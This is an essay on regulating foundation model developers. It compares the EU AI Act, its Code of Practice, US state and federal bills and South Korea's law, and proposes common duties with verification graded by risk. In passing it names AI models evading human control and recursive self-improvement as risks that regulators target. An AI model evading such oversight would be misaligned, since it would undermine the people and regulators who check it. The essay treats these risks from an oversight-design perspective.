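# Matching the Depth of Verification to Risk in the Regulation of Foundation Model Developers

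## Duties, verification and systemic risk

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Laws in the European Union and the United States now place duties on the organisations that build the most capable of these models, and some of those duties also apply to smaller developers. Typical duties include looking for risks, testing the model and keeping records. A law can impose these duties without settling whether, or how thoroughly, anyone checks that developers have met them. One approach is to give every developer the same basic duties, but check most developers' claims lightly and a few in depth, depending on how much damage their models could do.

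### Basic terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) adds to the definition of a foundation model that its training generally uses self-supervision, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, without people labelling the examples. After this first stage, called pretraining, a developer or customer can fine-tune the model on a smaller set of data for a particular job. EU law has a nearly identical category, the general-purpose AI model, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

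The developer is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available. The EU's legal term, "provider", is slightly broader. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it also covers a company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A company that only adapts another firm's model is usually not a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for becoming one at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

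Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A machine that performed 10^18 of these operations every second would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and places extra duties on its provider.

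The figure of 10^25 is a threshold, the measured value at which a developer or model moves into a higher tier. A tier is a class that the law treats alike. Thresholds place some models too high and others too low, so the EU also lets the Commission designate a model, which means placing it in the higher tier by decision, whatever its compute. A provider whose model has crossed the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the higher tier.

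Systemic risk is harder to define. It usually means a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or market, and it can come from a model's capabilities or from how many people rely on it. Anderljung and colleagues are concerned with capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, focus on reliance. If the entire economy relies on one model or a handful of models, a weakness in any of them affects everyone, even if that model's capabilities are modest.

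The EU definition combines the two ideas. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that equal or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret these provisions, and a regulator who borrows the term for a new law will face the same dispute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines systemic risk in one place and classifies models in another. On a literal reading, a model among the most advanced would fall in the higher tier even if near-perfect guardrails made it harmless. The paper argues that a model should have to pose systemic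 risk as well as have the capabilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it remains uncertain whether a risk has to meet all the conditions in the definition.

### Duties and checks

A duty is something the developer must do. Verification is checking, by someone outside the developer's own team, that the developer did it and that its claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim such as a figure for training compute, from evaluation, which measures or analyses something about a model or a company. For example, a developer might test whether its model can break into computer networks. The test is a capability evaluation, and running it is a duty if a law requires it. An outsider verifies the test by confirming that it took place as described, on the same version of the model that later went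 on sale.

Verification can be shallow or deep. In a shallow check, an official might only confirm that a document exists. In a deep one, a team of auditors might examine the model's internals, go through training and governance records and interview staff. Verification is deeper when the people doing it see more, stay longer, are more independent and take less on trust.

People who call for "stricter" regulation often run the two things together. A statute can contain forty demanding duties and provide no inspectors, or three simple duties and inspectors who visit every month. Since a legislature can hold either element constant while it varies the other, there are four possible combinations:

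- Same duties, same checks: a law could require every developer to file one standard test report, and have an official read each report for completeness whoever sent it.
- Same duties, graded checks: Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this within the leading group of AI companies, where auditors would examine the same four categories of risk everywhere but work to a higher level of assurance at the companies nearest the state of the art.
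- Graded duties, same checks: the EU AI Act resembles this on paper, because models with systemic risk attract extra duties while, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, describe, the same maximum fine hangs over every provider.
- Graded duties, graded checks: the 29 banks on the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) must hold more capital than other banks and also face higher expectations from their supervisors.

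Duties and verification sometimes overlap. A legal obligation to hire an outside auditor is formally a duty, but it makes more sense to count it as verification because its purpose is to test the developer's other claims.

### The case for common duties with graded checks

The main argument is that nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous. A dangerous capability can arise in a model without its developer predicting it, and can go undetected, which Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. They therefore aim their proposals at models that could have such capabilities, not only those known to have them. Somebody has to look for these capabilities before there is proof that they exist, and the developer is the one with the model, the data and the training records.

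Their paper is about highly capable models. The reason to extend its argument to every developer is that a regulator who hears only from developers above a threshold cannot tell whether the threshold is in the right place. For example, the Commission has the power to designate models that fall below 10^25 FLOP but are as capable as the leading ones, yet it can hardly use that power on a model it knows nothing about. Basic reports from every developer would supply that knowledge.

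Deep checks are expensive, and few people can do them. Brundage and colleagues expect the cost of an audit to rise with the level of assurance. Automation may lower that cost, but they think some of it will always remain. An audit team needs expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and corporate governance, and a single auditing firm may not have all of it. They list expanding the pool of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent problems. The two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible for anyone.

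A regulator should therefore send its scarce experts to the developers whose failures would spread furthest. Vipra and Korinek give a reason to think there are few of these. Training a leading model is expensive but running it costs little, so the top of the market tends towards a few producers, with intense competition behind them.

### The case against

Common duties would require all developers to write risk assessments, run tests and file the results, even though most will never build anything that could harm a whole society. Some of that work takes as long at a company of ten people as at a company of ten thousand. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn against overregulation that holds back innovation. Vipra and Korinek add that established companies may lobby for regulation that deters new entrants. A reporting duty that a large company barely notices but a start-up can hardly afford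 would deter them.

European legislators conceded part of this point. Providers of free and open-source models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare it for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Banking supervision also offers some support for the view that paperwork can distract from danger. The US Federal Reserve (2026) has directed its examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's soundness and to give less priority to procedural or documentation shortcomings. This direction reflects a regulator's judgement about priorities and does not measure harm.

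The other objection is that light checks may verify too little to be useful. Brundage and colleagues fear that even specialist auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and at the lower levels of assurance an auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. An office with thousands of filings and a few dozen experts will do worse, because it can confirm only that each report has the right headings.

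This also damages the argument from ignorance. Suppose a developer tests its model badly and honestly reports that it found no dangerous capabilities. The report passes a light check, which does not repeat the tests, and the model stays in the lower tier, where nobody examines it more closely. The same happens if a developer hides a bad result. Both developers can tell their customers that the regulator has their paperwork. Critics can reasonably conclude that it would be better to put demanding duties on a few developers, check them properly and leave the others alone.

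Much of the disagreement is about what a simple check can detect. Common duties are worth the burden if a few basic facts, such as training compute, headline test results and serious incidents, will usually identify a developer that belongs in a higher tier, but they are much less worthwhile if dangerous models look ordinary by those measures.

### A comparison with banks

Bank supervision works in a similar way. Every national bank, state member bank, insured state nonmember bank and savings association in the United States files a quarterly Call Report on its condition and income. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), its contents depend partly on the bank's size. Supervision beyond this report varies far more. Large firms have dedicated teams of examiners and a continuous supervisory presence, while small and simple ones get periodic examinations,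 according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation*. The reason is that a few large banks hold far more assets than thousands of small ones. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* counted 3,316 community banking organisations with combined assets of $3.1 trillion at the end of 2025, and eight systemically important banks with $16.7 trillion.

Banking supervision in the euro area has rough equivalents of a tier, a threshold and designation. According to the European Central Bank (ECB) paper *Organisation of supervision and oversight for less significant institutions*, every bank starts in the "less significant" class, under its national supervisor, and moves to direct ECB supervision if it meets any one of several criteria, including size and importance to the economy. The ECB reviews each bank's status at least once a year and, in exceptional cases, can take over supervision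 of a less significant bank.

The comparison with banking has limits. Bank regulators vary the duties as well as the checks, and the eight systemically important US banks must meet the strictest rules on capital, liquidity and planning for failure. Supervisors can also measure a bank's size from its balance sheet, but there is no comparable measure of an AI model's dangers.

Even with that advantage, supervisors missed the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which grew quickly and failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and that the policy of tailoring rules to different banks had impeded supervision by lowering standards and encouraging a less assertive approach. The Federal Reserve's inspector general placed more limited blame on tailoring, according to the law firm Davis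 Polk, finding that it weakened supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve now classes a bank as large at $100 billion, so on either account a fast-growing bank got too little attention while it was still below that threshold.

### The order of the work

A regulator that wants to give AI developers common duties but check some more closely than others has to make its decisions in roughly the right order. It starts with existing law, because many developers already have duties under it and a new text that ignored them would duplicate paperwork. Next it sets the common duties, since a checker needs a claim to check. After that it can decide whether to sort developers by compute, capability, reach or some mixture, and only then set the threshold and a way to correct classification errors.

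A regulator has to define the levels of verification before it can assign them to particular developers. It then has to find auditors and terms on which companies will give them access. This may well force it to revisit earlier decisions, because a threshold that puts thirty developers in the top tier is of little use if there are only enough auditors for six. Revision is the last task, but the law has to provide for it from the start. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and under that definition the list of frontier models changes with almost every major release.

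## What current laws ask of developers and how they check it

The European Union, South Korea and several US states already regulate foundation models, and members of the US Congress have put forward three more proposals. These can be compared by what they require of every developer they cover, what more they require of the top tier, and who checks compliance. The threshold for coverage varies. The EU's lowest tier starts at about 10^23 FLOP and California's at 10^26, a thousand times as much, so a small developer in Europe may have more duties than a much bigger one in California.

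### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 sets out what every provider owes:

- Technical documentation: the provider records how it trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations, the model's architecture and size, the training compute and the energy used. It must keep the record up to date and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
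- Information for downstream firms: a company that wants to build the model into its own product must receive enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet its own obligations under the Act.
- Copyright policy: the provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- Training-data summary: the provider publishes a summary of the content it trained on, using a template from the AI Office. For material scraped from the web, the template asks for the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies.

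None of these duties requires the provider to look for dangers. The technical documentation must describe the provider's testing, but Article 53 does not require any particular test. As the article is worded, a company that never examined whether its model could help with a cyberattack would have nothing to record on that point.

The open-source exemption from the documentation duties applies only below the top tier. To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Under Recital 103 of the Act, a provider should not benefit from the exemption if it charges for the model or makes money from it in other ways, such as paid technical support. Collecting users' personal data normally disqualifies a provider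 too, unless it uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as making money. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding. On this reading, a company that gives away its weights in order to sell support for them owes the full documentation.

A model usually enters the top tier by crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can designate others on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

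Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack.

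The EU requires risk identification and testing only of developers in the top tier. A regulator who wanted to require both of every developer could not just copy Article 53 and would have to extend part of Article 55 to the lower tier.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to demonstrate compliance, but those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance to the AI Office by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

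Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is much longer and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its signatories write a framework explaining how they will assess these risks and what level of risk they will accept. They then send the AI Office a report on each model, showing how they applied the framework. They must always consider four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. For example, signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days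 to report a death.

The Code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a top-tier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could exempt many models while so few people are qualified to test them.

Otherwise, the AI Office is responsible for checking, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act does not require any provider to hire an auditor, but in practice top-tier providers face closer checks as well as more duties. A lower-tier provider keeps its technical documentation and produces it on request, so the AI Office may never see it. Top-tier providers must notify the Commission of their models and, if they have signed the Code, submit reports and admit outside evaluators.

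Legislators have since amended other parts of the Act through the AI Omnibus package. One amendment bans AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would take more than three years to do that many. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore in the EU's top tier but outside the Californian law.

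Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and how to contact the developer, among other things. It must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

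A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must do much more. It must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents, and it must follow that framework and review it every year. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

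SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must disclose the extent to which it used third-party evaluators, but it may report that it used none. No official approves the developer's framework. The law relies on public disclosure, whistleblower protections and a ban on materially false statements. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework, so the attorney general has more to enforce when the framework makes precise commitments than when it is vague.

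New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought most of it into line with California's SB 53. It uses the same compute and revenue tests, and it also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The Act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which gives New York something closer to a standing supervisor. Neither the Act nor SB 53 requires an outside audit.

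Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a broader emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Similar requirements help companies, which can reuse much of one framework in several places, but do less to establish whether a framework is any good.

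California may soon go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November 2026 report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. The report also recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

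### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mostly regulates how businesses use AI. Any business that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the AI produces. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical devices or loan decisions, must have a risk management plan, provide human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. These obligations do not depend on how much compute was used to train the model.

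A separate rule covers the most powerful systems. To fall under it, a system must meet the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold set by an implementing decree, use the most advanced technology, and be capable of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

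The ministry checks compliance itself and can demand documents, send officials to inspect a business and order it to correct violations. Certification by outside bodies is voluntary. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A fine that small will do little to deter a company that spends billions on training, so the inspections and corrective orders matter much more.

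As in the EU, the developer of a foundation model has to look for risks only if the model is put to a sensitive use or the system is very powerful. A modest model used in a hospital can therefore bring risk management duties, which it would not under the Californian law.

### The federal proposals in the United States

None of the three federal proposals is law. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as the frontier oversight section of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the section as a separate bill. Trahan released a revised version in November.

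The July version sets unusually clear tiers, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, with both figures covering the past 36 months. Counting spending brings in heavily funded companies that have not yet sold much, which California's revenue test would leave in the lower tier.

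All frontier developers would publish a transparency report for each new model, including its risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, meet minimum requirements set by the under secretary, and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers would meet all of these requirements and also undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private body with access to unredacted records at any time.

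According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the auditor would certify that a company complies with its own framework, while the IVO would assess whether the framework, if followed, would reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The IVO's assessment is meant to identify weak frameworks, since a company with one could still pass the audit every year.

This improves on SB 53, which leaves both questions largely to the developer. However, the IVO would have to apply a very loose standard. Under the July bill, a developer has done enough to mitigate catastrophic risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass casualties, and two competent organisations could easily disagree. The developer also chooses and retains its IVO, which could compromise the IVO's judgement. To address this, the bill would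 require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the industry.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Companies that disobeyed could be penalized up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's ordinary duties.

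The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The November revision instead sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. Hashim and colleagues report that it also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The revision still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original bill, has not formally joined the revision.

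Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification here too. The main difference from the July FRONTIER bill is that, when nobody has found a problem, MONITOR still keeps the model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas FRONTIER lets the developer go ahead unless the government steps in.

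The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. The sponsors released an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Under the draft, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

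SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research, and they rate SAFE the strongest of the three proposals. Their main criticism is that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the press release for the outline, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so state laws could go further, as they could under the other two proposals.

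None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress. The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Leading US developers may therefore have auditors before Congress has decided what an audit should contain.

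### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. For FRONTIER it gives the tiers of the July bill.

| Regime | What everyone in scope owes | What the top tier adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training-data summary; open-source providers owe only the last two | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office; outside evaluators for top-tier signatories of the Code, with exceptions |
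| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 operations: transparency reports, incident reports | Above $500 million revenue: published framework, catastrophic-risk assessments | Attorney general, after a suspected violation; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California, with faster incident reports | Largely as in California | New state office and attorney general; no required audit |
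| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force) | Notice and labelling for generative AI; risk management for high-impact uses | Above 10^26 FLOP and other criteria: risk management over the system's life, results sent to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT; voluntary certification |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Above 10^26 operations: transparency reports with risk assessments, incident reports | Large: published framework. Very large: the same framework duties | Yearly auditor for large developers; licensed IVO as well for very large ones |
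| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Covers advanced models | Approval before release | Independent verifiers, with a federal regulator deciding |
| SAFE AI Act (proposal) | Covers frontier models: safety frameworks, incident reports | Federal safety standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

The July FRONTIER bill comes closest to giving all developers the same duties while varying how deeply they are checked. A large developer's own duties barely change as it grows, but the checks on it deepen from a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework to continuous assessment of whether the framework is good enough. However, the bill covers only developers above 10^26 operations, and the smallest of those do not need a framework.

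Of the laws in force, the EU AI Act covers the most foundation model developers, but the duties it places on all of them are mainly to document how they built their models. A legislature could combine the EU's wide scope with FRONTIER's two depths of verification. It would still have to write the central duty, which is for every foundation model developer to look for risks and test for them, because no law in force requires this.

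## Writing the duties that every developer owes

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the draft AI Act in which Article 28b required every provider of a foundation model to look for risks and test for them. Negotiators replaced the article with tiered duties six months later. Article 28b remains the fullest legal draft of common duties, and anyone writing a new one can learn from its wording and from the arguments against it.

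### Article 28b

The article applied to every foundation model. The Parliament's definition, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, set no minimum for compute, revenue or number of users, and an open-source licence made no difference. The main duties were these:

- Risks: the provider had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not mitigate.
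- Testing: the model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. The provider had to assess these through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts.
- Data: the provider could use only datasets that it had examined for suitable sources and possible bias.
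- Documentation: the provider had to write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years.
- Administration: the provider needed a quality management system and had to register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. The position passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file.

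Article 28b did little to ensure that anyone checked providers' compliance. It mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, and it did not require anyone to read the documentation that providers kept. Checking would have been hard in any case, because the article did not specify what level of predictability or corrigibility was appropriate. Technical standards were supposed to supply this detail, but they did not exist yet. The Parliament's text gave the Commission until two months after the Act's entry into force just to request them.

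### The 2023 dispute over tiers

The Parliament had to agree on a final text with the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. The three institutions had held four rounds of talks by 24 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted two tiers for foundation models.

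*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, proposed three tiers of providers. About 10 providers of cutting-edge models would have to meet every requirement. About 14 providers of other general-purpose models would have to meet some of them, and more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have to meet fewer still. Six companies belonged to both of the top two tiers, so the blueprint counted only about 18 developers of general-purpose models.

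A regulator could have handled common duties for 18 developers quite easily, but the field has grown. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI has since identified at least 201 models that meet the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model, and another 126 that may. Some developers have several models, so there are fewer companies than models, but the figures still suggest that an office receiving a file on each model should plan for hundreds of files.

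Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models accepted two tiers but wanted every commercial or well-resourced developer to publish a transparency report. The report would cover 14 standard items, including compute, data sources, evaluations, and foreseeable risks with the measures taken against each. Developers of high-impact models would have further duties, such as external audits and internal red-teaming, in which a company's own testers attack its model to find weaknesses.

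The Stanford researchers also estimated roughly what each item would cost developers beyond the work they already did for themselves or their clients. They rated eleven items "minimal cost" and the other three, which covered data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations, "some cost". The researchers left out lawyers' time and acknowledged that their estimates might be wrong. They invited companies that complained about compliance costs to name the items that were too expensive. A developer that had never evaluated its model would pay more than one that did so routinely.

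In its discussion paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google opposed size-based tiers. It argued that compute, training data and user numbers are poor guides to risk, and that any extra tier should depend on how a model performs in tests. Google supported internal red-teaming but called universal external testing disproportionate, because the field had no settled standards and perhaps too few qualified testers. It also wanted developers to disclose their policies for managing risk but not the specific risks, since published weaknesses could help attackers. This is a good reason to keep some results confidential, but a regulator who sees only the policies cannot tell whether they worked. Giving the regulator a confidential file and publishing a summary would meet most of the concern.

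France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) rejected two tiers and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and opposed untested rules for foundation models. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a short document that might cover the model's size, intended use, limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards. Developers would face no penalties at first, but a sanction system could follow if they repeatedly broke the codes and failed to fix the problem. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the move made a tiered compromise look less likely.

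The EU still adopted a tiered approach. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) divided the duties much as Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act do. It kept documentation as a common duty but moved risk assessment and adversarial testing to models with systemic risk. The requirement for a quality management system was dropped, and a published list of models with systemic risk replaced the general register.

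Not all of the Parliament's opponents objected to a common duty on risk. Stanford's report for ordinary models had an entry for risks and mitigations, and the three governments suggested including red-teaming results in every model card. Google agreed that foundation models benefit from risk assessment but wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. The main disputes were about how much to require, who should check compliance and whether to punish failures. A much shorter version of Article 28b might therefore attract more support than the original did.

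### What a workable minimum contains

The file that every developer completes has to be short enough for a start-up to fill in and specific enough for readers to spot a bad answer. It needs a list of risks, test results, and enough background for another expert to understand the risks and the results.

The risk list should have some fixed rows and some blank ones. The four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of human control and weapons, could fill the fixed rows, and developers would use the blank ones for any other risks their own model raises. For each risk, the developer records whether it kept or dismissed the risk, and why. For the risks it kept, it also describes what it did to reduce them and what danger remains. The reasons for dismissing a risk deserve particular care, because a developer is unlikely to look again at a danger it has ruled out. A checker can test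 a reason like "The model solved none of the 40 hacking exercises", but not one like "We consider this unlikely".

The regulator should choose the tests, perhaps five or six, and every developer should run all of them. If developers chose their own tests, they could avoid those they expected to fail, and nobody could compare the results. For each test, the file gives the exact version of the model, the date, the settings, the number of attempts, any tools the model could use and the score. These details matter because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. A short set of tests cannot show that a model is safe, but it can identify models that need a closer look. Questions end up in training data once they are public, so the regulator should hold some back and replace them regularly.

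The background section should let an expert who has never met the team repeat a test and understand the reasoning. The Commission's 2023 compromise has a good list to borrow from, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and the main design choices with the assumptions behind them. The file should also state the training compute and how the developer calculated it. Before the duty takes effect, the regulator could give a few trial files to outside experts and see how many can reproduce the scores.

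### Wording a duty so that someone can check it

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A principle sets an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule prescribes an action, such as evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date quickly. The paper recommends that regulation of frontier developers start mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and probably move towards rules over time.

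Schuett and colleagues' advice assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, and they accept that more rules may be better where their assumptions fail. A ten-person firm cannot easily pay a lawyer to work out what "appropriate" means, and an official who spends an hour on its file will not settle the question either. The duties that every developer owes, which are only lightly checked, should therefore consist mostly of rules, even if the top tier is governed mostly by principles. To keep the rules current, the statute can require developers to run tests and list those tests in a schedule that the regulator can amend.

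The clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from any law.

| Subject | Vague clause | Checkable clause | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | The developer shall consider foreseeable risks. | Before release, the developer shall mark each risk in Schedule 1 as kept or dismissed, citing a test result or a fact about the model. | Look for empty rows and follow up one citation |
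| Tests | The developer shall test the model appropriately. | The developer shall run every test in Schedule 2 on the version it will release and keep the outputs for five years. | Compare version numbers and repeat one test |
| Compute | The developer shall disclose the resources it used. | The developer shall state training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and show the calculation. | Redo the calculation |
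| Updates | The developer shall keep the file current. | The developer shall repeat the tests before releasing a retrained version and amend the file within 30 days of the release. | Compare the dates |

The compute clause has a close precedent. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks a provider whose model crosses the top-tier threshold to report the model's compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and to describe how it estimated that figure. The same clause would also work for much smaller models.

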